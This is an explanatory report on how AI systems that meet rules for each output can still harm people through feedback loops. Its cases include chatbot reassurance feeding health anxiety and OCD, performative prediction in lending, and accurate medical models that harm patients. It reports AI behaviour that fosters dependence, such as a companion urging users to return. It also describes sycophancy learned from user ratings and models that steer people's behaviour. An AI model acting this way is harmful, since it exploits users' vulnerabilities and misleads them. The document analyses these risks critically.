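# How AI systems can follow every rule at each step and still cause harm through feedback loops

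## Rules for single outputs and how repeated use can get around them

Developers usually check an AI system's outputs one at a time. They ask whether an answer is true, whether a loan decision treats two applicants alike, or whether a recommended video breaks a content policy. A system can pass every check and still do damage over months of use, because its outputs change people and data, and those changes affect its later outputs. Researchers have studied this problem in lending, policing and social media, and more recently in chatbots.

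*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) describes a 56-year-old woman who finished treatment for early breast cancer eighteen months ago and has no sign of disease. She fears that the cancer will return, and she gradually goes from asking a chatbot about it now and then to asking several times a day. She asks whether a pain means the cancer is back, rewords the question until the answer reassures her, feels better briefly and asks again. She turns to her clinical team less, and tells her psychiatrist that the chatbot "is always available and never gets tired of me". The woman is a composite created for teaching from recurring clinical patterns, so her case doesn't show how often this happens.

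Suppose every reply she received was true, courteous and within the developer's policy. A reviewer who read any one of them would find nothing to correct. Sidiropoulou and colleagues distinguish a "model error", which is a false or misleading output, from a "pathway error", which is an exchange that leads to an unsafe clinical consequence, even if every statement in it is correct. Her doctors could easily miss the pattern too. The same article cites a 2026 survey of 400 people with cancer and caregivers, in which 24 per cent had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69 per cent of those users had not told a physician.

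Real people report something close to the composite. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people repeat certain acts to relieve the distress of unwanted thoughts. Thirty-one posts described compulsions that involved AI, most often asking it for reassurance, and many of those posters wanted to know how to stop. One poster supposed that friends now saw an improvement, but the poster was taking the questions to ChatGPT instead. Barkhuff selected posts by the forum's relevance ranking and was the only coder, so the count shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

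### Outputs, states and loops

An output-level rule is a requirement, such as "say nothing false", that someone can check by looking at one output and its immediate context. The state is whatever carries over from one step to the next. For the woman in the example, it includes her habit of asking and her beliefs about what a pain means. In other cases it may be a group's credit scores or the data a developer uses to train the next model. The trajectory is the whole sequence of outputs and states over time. A chat log holds only part of it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a user's interpretation, advice from other people and events outside the conversation also affect what follows.

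A feedback loop is a cycle where outputs change the state and the changed state shapes later outputs or their effects. The idea comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of a textbook chapter, defines feedback as a connection between two systems in which each influences the other. Engineers call the loop closed when the cycle is complete and open when something interrupts it.

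A system can accumulate state without forming a feedback loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of a training set that gains a new record for every person the system assesses, whatever it decides. The system has memory, but its decisions don't influence what enters that memory, so there is no loop through the data. The cancer survivor's case does contain a loop, because the relief that follows an answer makes her more likely to ask again.

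Feedback loops can amplify a change or damp it. In an amplifying loop, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. In a damping loop, a change triggers something that reduces it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which misleads newcomers because positive feedback is often unwanted.

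Either kind can involve reassurance. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) describe how seeking reassurance briefly ends the distress, which strengthens the urge to seek it again. Other people usually hold this cycle back, because relatives tire, friends object and clinicians set limits. A chatbot will typically answer the twentieth version of a question as readily as the first. This depends on its design, though, and one of Barkhuff's posters reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering. Zaboski and colleagues present their account as hypotheses and note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that OCD treatment depends on.

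The idea that a statement can change the facts it describes is much older than AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gave that name to a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. In a footnote, he mentions the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prophecy does not come true.

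### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A developer worries that people may come to use its assistant too much and adopts a rule: no conversation may directly add more than 0.1 minute, or six seconds, to the time a person spends with the assistant each day. Every conversation complies, and every one adds the full 0.1. Write x(t) for daily use in minutes after t conversations, starting from zero, and g for the proportion by which existing use grows or shrinks from one conversation to the next. Then

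x(t+1) = (1 + g) × x(t) + 0.1

If g is zero, there is no feedback, and daily use reaches 20 minutes after 200 conversations. Daily use instead reaches about 257 minutes, more than four hours, if each conversation also increases existing use by 2 per cent, and only about 5 minutes if each conversation reduces it by 2 per cent.

| Conversations so far | Use shrinks by 2% each time | No feedback | Use grows by 2% each time |
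|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 min | 1.0 min | 1.1 min |
| 50 | 3.2 min | 5.0 min | 8.5 min |
| 100 | 4.3 min | 10.0 min | 31.2 min |
| 200 | 4.9 min | 20.0 min | 257.4 min |

The rule covers only the 0.1 minutes that each conversation adds directly, not g. A reviewer could read all 200 transcripts, confirm that they all comply, and still not know which column of the table applies to the user. Of the 257 minutes in the last column, the conversations directly added 20, and the other 237 are growth on earlier use. By the end, daily use rises by more than five minutes per conversation, but the compliance check still counts only the six seconds added directly.

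A short trial would hardly help. After ten conversations the three cases lie about six seconds apart, which no one could pick out from the ordinary variation in a person's day. Nor does a stricter limit do much against an amplifying loop. With a cap of 0.05 minute the user still reaches 257 minutes, only some 35 conversations later. Under damping, by contrast, the cap does settle the matter: use levels off at 5 minutes, the point at which the 2 per cent loss equals the 0.1 gained. (That is the simplest of the conditions under which a rule on each output does limit the long-run total.)

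Averages also mislead here because users differ. Suppose use grows by 2 per cent per conversation for half the users and shrinks by 2 per cent for the other half. The average of g is zero, so there seems to be no feedback, yet average use after 200 conversations is about 131 minutes, not 20. The users with the amplifying loop account for nearly all of it.

The example is crude because it keeps g constant to simplify the arithmetic. Growth at a steady percentage would fill all 1,440 minutes of the day by the 287th conversation, but work, sleep and boredom would limit real habits long before that. Only measurement can determine how large the feedback is for actual users and how soon it fades.

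### Four routes to harm

Harm can also accumulate without a feedback loop (the middle column of the table). For example, a person might mention an employer in one conversation, an illness in another and a street name in a third. No single disclosure matters much, but Li and colleagues observe that details people share for separate tasks can reveal a good deal more when combined. A limit on the total disclosed would address this if someone kept track of that total.

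Amplification within one user is harder to catch because the amount each output adds no longer predicts the result. Some experimental evidence suggests that the style of a reply can affect how much a person feels the need to come back. In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, Wang (2026) asked 380 adults in China to recall a recent upset and then discuss it, over three turns each, with a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The companion helped a randomly chosen half of them to name the feeling, reinterpret the event and pick a way to cope. It soothed the rest, stressed that it was always available and encouraged them to return.

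Negative feeling fell by about the same amount with both versions, 1.67 points on a seven-point scale with the coping version and 1.61 with the reassuring one. Users rated the two about equally warm, empathetic and helpful. But those who had received reassurance felt more need of the AI for similar relief in future, at 4.32 points against 3.31. The effect size d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.97, and 0.2 usually counts as small. The users who had received reassurance also recovered less in a later task without the AI.

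The experiment covered a single session, and Wang notes that it measured short-term beliefs and intentions, not dependence. It cannot show that the feeling of need would have grown over a second and third session, which a loop requires. The reassuring companion was also instructed to invite people back, and an output-level rule against such invitations would have caught it. The result is therefore evidence against rules that test only for warmth and helpfulness, but it does not show that the difference could not be seen in the text.

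Small effects can also add up over a population without anyone using a system twice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accurate and reassuring answer about chest pain leads one reader in 100,000 to put off a doctor's visit that would have mattered. Among 100 million readers, 1,000 would put off such a visit. No reviewer could find this harm in the answer, and no reader's own history would reveal it, since that person might have stayed home anyway. Only a comparison between large groups could detect it. Benefits add up in the same way when an answer leads slightly more people to see a doctor in time.

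The remaining route is through the data that later models learn from. Pagan and colleagues point to hiring software that gets data on skills only from candidates the employer hired, and lending software that gets data on repayment only from people who received a loan. If the first model wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers, the next one has no repayment records from them to correct the mistake. Losing users can have a similar effect. A speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away, leaving the developer with recordings only from native speakers, and a model trained on those may serve non-native speakers even worse. If a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings, and users rate agreeable answers highly, later models may learn sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what the user says or wants to hear, which can harm people who never used the earlier model.

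The four routes can operate together. Pagan and colleagues, who reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions, found that loops could reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it. Showing that a loop exists therefore does not establish its effect on bias.

### When a change counts as harm

Teaching and good advice change people. A student who spends four hours a day learning Portuguese with an assistant fits the last column of the table as well as the anxious patient does. Li and colleagues think that safety work neglects trajectories, but they insist that a change in the user is not by itself evidence of harm, and that an assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI. Worse anxiety before each scan would be an adverse outcome, as would a longer delay before the patient reports a new symptom to her doctors, but minutes of use would not.

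The claim also depends on what chatbot use is compared with. One of Barkhuff's posters explained that the alternative to asking ChatGPT was to keep asking their parents. Reassurance from relatives tends to make OCD worse too, so for that person the chatbot may have replaced one harmful habit with another, or with a more convenient version of the same one. The chatbot looks bad compared with no reassurance from anyone, but it is hard to say whether it is worse than asking the parents. Wang's experiment compares two styles of reply and has no group without a chatbot. Its results can help a designer choose between the styles, but they don't show whether the reassured users ended up worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

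Sometimes the comparison favours the AI. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 150 patients with newly diagnosed tumours, in which ChatGPT-assisted counselling was associated with lower anxiety and depression before the second round of chemotherapy. Patients also used ChatGPT to raise sensitive concerns that they had not mentioned to their clinicians. These findings are compatible with the composite of the woman who cannot stop asking, because they concern different patients, arrangements for use and periods of time.

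Researchers have studied these questions using several kinds of evidence. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, and simulations show how a loop could unfold, but neither can establish that real people behave as assumed. Experiments on AI models show how retraining changes the models. Field experiments and randomised trials can identify causes, but only for the people and weeks they cover. Usage records and case reports come from real deployment over longer periods, but the heaviest users may have been lonelier or more anxious before they started.

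## When rules on each output limit long-run harm and when they cannot

In the worked example, a cap on what each conversation adds limited daily use when the habit faded by itself, but not when it reinforced itself. Whether such a rule works depends on how the state changes from one output to the next. Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, gives an exact condition for when the rule works.

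### When a rule is enough

Write s(t) for the state at step t and o(t) for the output. A function F gives the next state:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), o(t))

Engineers call a set K of states a controlled invariant set if, from every state in K, at least one available output leads to a state in K. Given such a set that contains no harmful states, the rule is that the system may produce output o in state s only if F(s, o) is in K.

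A system that starts in K and obeys this rule never reaches a harmful state, however long it runs. The proof is by induction. The starting state s(0) is in K by assumption. If s(t) is in K, the rule permits at least one output, so the system can continue. Every permitted output leads to a state in K, so s(t+1) is also in K. Every state the system reaches is therefore in K, which contains no harmful states.

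According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, engineers can guarantee a constraint for all time if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set. This condition is necessary because the states from which some endless sequence of outputs avoids harm themselves form a controlled invariant set. The next state on such a sequence also belongs to the set, since the rest of the sequence still avoids harm. From any state outside the set, every sequence of outputs eventually leads to harm.

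In the damped version of the worked example, use settles at 5 minutes a day, and K is the range from 0 to 5 minutes. This is the best case for output-level rules because the same cap is safe everywhere in K, so nobody needs to know the person's daily use.

### Dead ends

A state can lie outside K and still be harmless. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour but has not hit anything yet.

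The same thing can happen to a habit. Suppose that more than 60 minutes a day would harm a person, that use grows by 2 per cent with each conversation, and that the assistant can reduce use by up to one minute per conversation, say by suggesting a break. At 50 minutes, growth adds one minute, which the assistant can just offset. Above 50, growth adds more than the assistant can remove. A person at 52 minutes is still under the limit, but will pass 60 at the 82nd conversation even if the assistant discourages use as strongly as it can every time.

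A rule that no conversation may take daily use above 60 minutes fails here. At 52 minutes it permits almost anything, including replies that encourage more use. Every output complies until use reaches about 59.8 minutes, and then no available output complies. Engineers call this a loss of recursive feasibility. A rule is recursively feasible if having a permitted option now guarantees having one at the next step. A rule that works must set its limit at 50 minutes and start restricting outputs slightly before that. At 49.5 minutes, the assistant must already discourage use by about half a minute.

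Looking further ahead does not solve the problem by itself. Starting from 52 minutes, a plan covering the next ten conversations shows no violation. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes controllers that plan several steps, carry out the first and then plan again. It proves that such a controller can always find another plan that meets its constraints if each plan ends inside a controlled invariant set, because it can drop the step it has just taken, keep the rest of the plan and add one more step within the set. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same argument, with the caveat that it assumes an exact model and fixed constraints.

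Aircraft come close enough to those conditions for the method to save lives. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and its instruments measure its altitude. Nobody has an equally good model of how a person's habits respond to a chatbot, and often nobody measures those habits.

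### When nobody can see the state

Two people ask an assistant whether an ache in the ribs could mean that their cancer has returned. One has never asked before, and the other has asked nineteen times that day. Suppose that plain reassurance helps the newcomer and strengthens the other person's compulsion. A reviewer who sees only the question and the answer must give the same verdict on both. More generally, if two states look identical to the reviewer and no output is safe in both, then no rule based on what the reviewer sees can be safe. (Beliefs can be the hidden state too, since a true answer may mislead one reader and not another.)

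If some output is safe in both states, a rule can require it, but this may be much stricter than necessary in one of them. In the usage example, a person at 50 minutes stays within K only if the assistant discourages use by a full minute. A rule that doesn't depend on daily use would have to require the same in every conversation, even with someone opening the assistant for the first time.

A developer might answer that all this shows only that the rule was badly written. Where the developer can measure the state and predict its changes, the induction proof supports that answer. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out a precise version for harms that add up. Give each output a cost c(t) that is never negative, allow a total budget B, and keep track of what remains:

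b(0) = B, and b(t+1) = b(t) − c(t)

The total stays within B if and only if c(t) is no greater than the remaining budget, b(t), at every step. Anyone who knows the remaining budget can therefore apply the long-run limit as a limit on each output. The harm counted in c(t) must also reflect the state, because a budget for direct additions alone would leave out the growth that an amplifying loop adds.

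To enforce a budget on how much a person reveals across separate conversations about work, illness and home, the developer has to keep a running record of what the person has revealed, which the person may not want. Recognising the twentieth question about a rib likewise requires a history of someone's health worries. A person can get around both measures by using a second account or another company's assistant. Counting similar questions within one conversation is much easier and requires no profile. A rule that tracks a running total therefore works well for harms that build up within a session, but less and less well as harm spreads over months and across several companies' products.

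### Limits on the average

Designers who cannot guarantee safety at every step sometimes limit the average harm. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a designer looks for the most useful policy that satisfies

E[c(s(0), o(0)) + c(s(1), o(1)) + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the trajectories that might occur and d is the permitted expected total. Unlike a cap on each output, this limit counts accumulation: a cap of 0.1 per step lets costs reach 20 over 200 steps. But it says nothing about who bears the cost. If one user in a hundred incurs a cost of 50 and the others incur none, the average is 0.5, and the system satisfies a limit of 1.

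Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe limits on the average total as trading strict guarantees for average ones. A designer can instead require the total to stay within the limit on every trajectory, with probability one. Wachi and colleagues note that this usually improves safety but lowers performance. The choice matters most when only a small group of users has the amplifying loop.

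### Harms that no single trajectory contains

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of executions, or complete runs of a program. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. A safety property rules out some bad thing. If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. "Say nothing false" is a simple safety property because each violation is contained in a single output.

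A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. An example is "The patient comes to manage without the assistant." No finite chat log can refute this, since she may still manage next year. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An evaluator can turn the patient's case into a safety property by requiring her to manage within 90 days, because a finite log can then show that she missed the deadline.

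Whether an execution satisfies a safety or liveness property depends on that execution alone. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, show that some requirements depend on the whole set of executions, and they call a requirement on that set a hyperproperty. One example is a limit on mean response time over all executions, since whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

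Diversity is another hyperproperty. A service might recommend either novel A or novel B to each reader, under a requirement that both novels reach some readers. Sending A to half the readers and B to the rest meets the requirement. Any rule that judges each reader's case separately and allows this must permit both "this reader gets A" and "this reader gets B", so it also allows the service to send A to everybody. Giving the rule more information about each reader doesn't help. The developer could require the service to toss a coin for each reader, which would very probably produce diversity in a large population, but no single recommendation would show whether the service had tossed it.

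Privacy can have the same structure. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares. Any one share is harmless, but the system must never release all k across its executions. For a fixed k, an auditor can check this by treating k executions as one large execution and applying the usual induction argument. It is harder to show that a diversity requirement has been violated, because after any finite run of A's the next reader may get B. An evaluator has to fix the group and the period in advance, for example all readers in March.

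One could also define the state as everything all readers have received so far. The induction proof would then apply to diversity too, but checking an output would require that entire record, not just the output and its immediate context.

Even if all of this is true, there is a strong case for output-level rules, because people can predict and audit them. An auditor who finds a false statement can point to the sentence. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a separate safety filter is generally easier to verify than the system it supervises, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that system changes. This would suit a developer that replaces its models every few months. Rules that depend on the state are also harder to explain to users, since two people may get different answers to the same question due to a history neither can inspect.

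These are good reasons to keep output-level rules for harms contained in a single output. But an audit certifies only what the rule covers, and a rule doesn't have to ignore the state to be auditable. The filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe take the state as an input at every step.

### The self-torturer

Defenders also argue that adults choose each conversation for themselves and are responsible for the result. The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case that challenges this argument. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. As the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011) describes it, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may stay at his current setting or permanently go up by one and receive $10,000. No single step noticeably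 increases his pain, but at the highest settings he is in agony and would gladly return all the money to be at zero again.

Quinn thought the self-torturer's predicament was ordinary. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes, he compares it to eating one more bite or smoking one more cigarette. Unlike most people, the self-torturer can try all the settings once a week and compare them. He knows how he will feel at later settings, yet each further step still looks worthwhile. A monthly report on time spent with an assistant might therefore do little for a user in the same position.

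One reply is that the set-up may be wrong. If 0 and 1,000 feel different, perhaps some neighbouring pair differs in a way that enough careful comparisons would reveal. Another reply is that the man's preferences are defective because they run in a circle: he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Orthodox theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. But even if his preferences are defective, that does not settle where he should stop.

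Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. When he reaches it, however, one more step will still look better to him than stopping. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) discusses three approaches to such cases, one of which considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. In terms of the induction proof, the stopping point is the edge of K. By choosing one, the man replaces a rule about steps ("accept any increase you cannot feel") with a rule about the state ("never go above 15").

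The self-torturer case weakens the appeal to users' choices but does not defeat it. Agreeing to each of a thousand steps is different from agreeing to where they lead, so a developer cannot treat a long series of willing conversations as consent to the outcome. But this does not by itself entitle the developer to overrule the user. Quinn's solution suggests letting users set their own limits in advance, which respects their choice and may avoid the need for a profile. Real users are also less trapped than the self-torturer because they can cut back, though often with difficulty. However, a user's choices do not settle whether harm to other people is acceptable.

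### The harmless torturers

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a thousand torturers who, in the "Bad Old Days", each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

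Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if nobody could perceive those effects. He explains in two ways why the harmless torturers act wrongly. If pain can worsen by an amount too small to notice, as he believes, each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and these additions sum to a large amount. If pain cannot worsen imperceptibly, each torturer harms nobody but acts wrongly by knowingly joining a group that together inflicts great suffering.

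Another case separates the two explanations. Only one torturer turns up for work, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but many people disagree, so he recommends the less controversial explanation, which appeals to what the group does together.

Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. If the victims end up reporting severe pain, their reports must change at some points along the way. Suppose there are ten such points in a thousand turns. A torturer who does not know how many turns came before has about a one in a hundred chance of causing a noticeable increase in pain, and that expected harm is enough to make the act wrong. On this view, there is no puzzle about how harmless acts add up to harm, because the acts are not harmless.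 The reply suits the earlier chest pain example, where each reader faces a small probability of serious harm. It is less convincing when the damage is a gradual shift in habit or opinion and nobody would report a change at any point.

A company whose assistant talks to one person a thousand times is like a torturer in Parfit's Bad Old Days in that the same agent performs every act. Parfit can then appeal to the total effect of what that agent does, and the dispute about imperceptible pain makes no difference. The case is harder when several companies' systems each slightly affect the same person or public. Parfit can then appeal to what the group does together, but his principle covers only those who know that the acts together cause suffering and believe that enough others will act in the same way. A company that has never measured the cumulative effect could say that it doesn't know, so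 the principle needs a separate duty to find out.

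## Theory of predictions that change what they predict

A company that wants to know how its system affects people will usually look first at the data it collects while the system is running, but the system has already influenced that data. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. If she does default, the bank's records will show that the prediction was correct, but not whether she would have defaulted at a lower rate.

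In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Merton's self-fulfilling and suicidal prophecies are both performative in this sense. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an example of each in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. People watch more of a video that a platform expects them to like, because the platform displays it prominently, whereas drivers crowd onto a road that a forecast describes as quiet.

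Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a forecast could be correct if publishing it changed the outcome. Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. For example, if a candidate is forecast to win 0 per cent of the vote, the actual share cannot be lower, and if the forecast is 100 per cent, the actual share cannot be higher. If the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast moves from 0 to 100 per cent, at least one forecast must equal the result it produces. That result may still differ from the one voters would have produced without any forecast.

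### A model and the data it produces

In ordinary machine learning, a developer has a fixed source of data and looks for the model with the lowest loss, which is the average penalty for its errors. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) is the data that the population produces once the developer deploys that model. The performative risk of a model is its loss on the data it induces:

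PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, because it both makes the predictions and shapes the outcomes. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. To find one, a developer has to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

Most developers do something simpler. They collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to it, deploy that one and repeat:

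θ(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point.

A biased coin from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the stable and optimal models differ. Each person has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and an outcome, which is either 1 or 0. The model predicts that the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.5 + θx. The actual probability is

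0.5 + μx + εθx

where μ is the strength of the link between feature and outcome without the model, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let both be 0.2, and let outcome 1 mean that a borrower repays a loan. If the model predicts 50 per cent for everybody (θ = 0), 70 per cent of borrowers with x = +1 repay, and 30 per cent of those with x = −1.

Ordinary learning on that data gives θ = 0.2, which matches the 70 and 30 per cent rates exactly. Once the bank deploys this model, the rates move to 74 and 26 per cent. Each retraining sets θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.2 × θ(t). Starting from zero, this gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts rates of 75 and 25 per cent, which are the rates that occur.

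The optimal model has θ = 0.333. To see why, suppose the loss is the squared error. If an outcome has probability p and the model predicts q, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (p − q)² measures how wrong the model is about the outcome's probability. Substituting the coin's formulas gives PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

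| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, x = +1 | Actual repayment, x = +1 | Unpredictability | Model's error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates the chance that borrowers with x = +1 will repay and understates it for the others by the same amount. It still has the lowest loss because its exaggerated predictions influence borrowers in ways that make repayment easier to predict.

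Borrowers with x = −1 are worse off under the stable and optimal models. Thirty per cent of them repay when the model treats everyone alike, compared with 25 per cent under the stable model and 23.3 per cent under the optimal one. If outcome 1 meant illness instead of repayment, the same model would make people with x = −1 healthier and those with x = +1 sicker, but the numbers in the table would be the same. Low loss on the induced data therefore does not show whether people are better off.

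There are two ways to lower the loss, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving people towards data on which the loss is lower. In the coin example, switching from the stable to the optimal model is pure steering. An evaluator who tested the optimal model on data collected under the stable one would reject it, because its loss would be 0.1944, compared with the current 0.1875. After deployment, however, its loss would be 0.1833. A company that tries out models on live users and keeps whichever has the lowest loss could therefore steer people without anyone intending it.

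A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining on current data and seeing if that produces a better model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model gives rise to never contradicts it. A developer cannot check whether a model is optimal in this way, because current data does not show how people would behave under another model.

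### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold. First, the loss must be strongly convex, which means that its graph against the model's parameters is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Any given data then has one best model. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that a small change in the model or the data changes the bowl's slope only slightly. Third, the model's influence on the data must be below a limit that depends on the bowl's shape. They measure this influence by sensitivity, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were heaps of soil.

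The proof compares two models and retrains once from each. The distance between the two retrained models is at most

(sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature) × distance between the original models

where smoothness is the fastest rate at which the slope can change. If the factor in brackets is less than 1, every round brings any two starting points closer together, so all of them end at the same stable model. In the coin example the distance to 0.25 shrinks to a fifth each time, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

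Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast probability of a jam is at least 0.5, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of 1 leaves the road empty, so a model retrained on that data forecasts 0. The road then jams, the next model forecasts 1, and the cycle repeats. The drivers' response jumps at 0.5 in this example, but even weak and gradual influence doesn't guarantee that retraining settles. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that is a straight line instead of a bowl, for which retraining swings between the two most extreme models however small the influence is.

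The paper shows that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions have only a weak influence on outcomes. This is reassuring for a developer who wants accurate predictions, but not for the borrowers, whose outcomes under either model may be some way from what they would have been without one.

The theory also leaves out much of what this report calls the state. The distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model today or in two years must produce the same data. A patient whose urge to ask for reassurance grows with each answer breaks that assumption, because her response depends on her history and not only on the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data depends on the past, and retraining can still converge in some of them. But the distribution map still has to be specified. When Perdomo and colleagues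 simulated retraining on a real credit dataset, they had to assume how applicants would alter their records in response to the model.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Medicine offers a clearer case of harm, because doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat. The two main measures of such models are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of patients given a 70 per cent chance of the outcome will have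 it. A model that predicts a 51 per cent chance of survival for every patient who will survive and 49 per cent for everyone else discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them low scores and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from patients who would benefit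 and giving it to patients who do not.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. Before deployment, 100 of the 200 patients survive, and the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, the fast-growing group no longer receives treatment and only 80 patients survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because using the model has widened the survival gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored discrimination by AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

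People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10 per cent risk, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. Someone who judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar expectation for a system that warns Wisconsin schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. If the warnings work, some of those pupils should stay in school, which would make the predictions look less accurate.

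Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when each pattern occurs in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, giving it only to patients with high scores cannot lower the AUC. When the outcome is survival, this policy is harmful if doctors previously treated everyone, because some patients lose a treatment that helps, but beneficial if they previously treated no one. The AUC can rise by the same amount in both cases, so anyone interpreting it needs to know what doctors did before. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful models with good discrimination appeared under ordinary treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

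Calibration is more informative. For each group of patients,

change in outcome = change in treatment × effect of treatment

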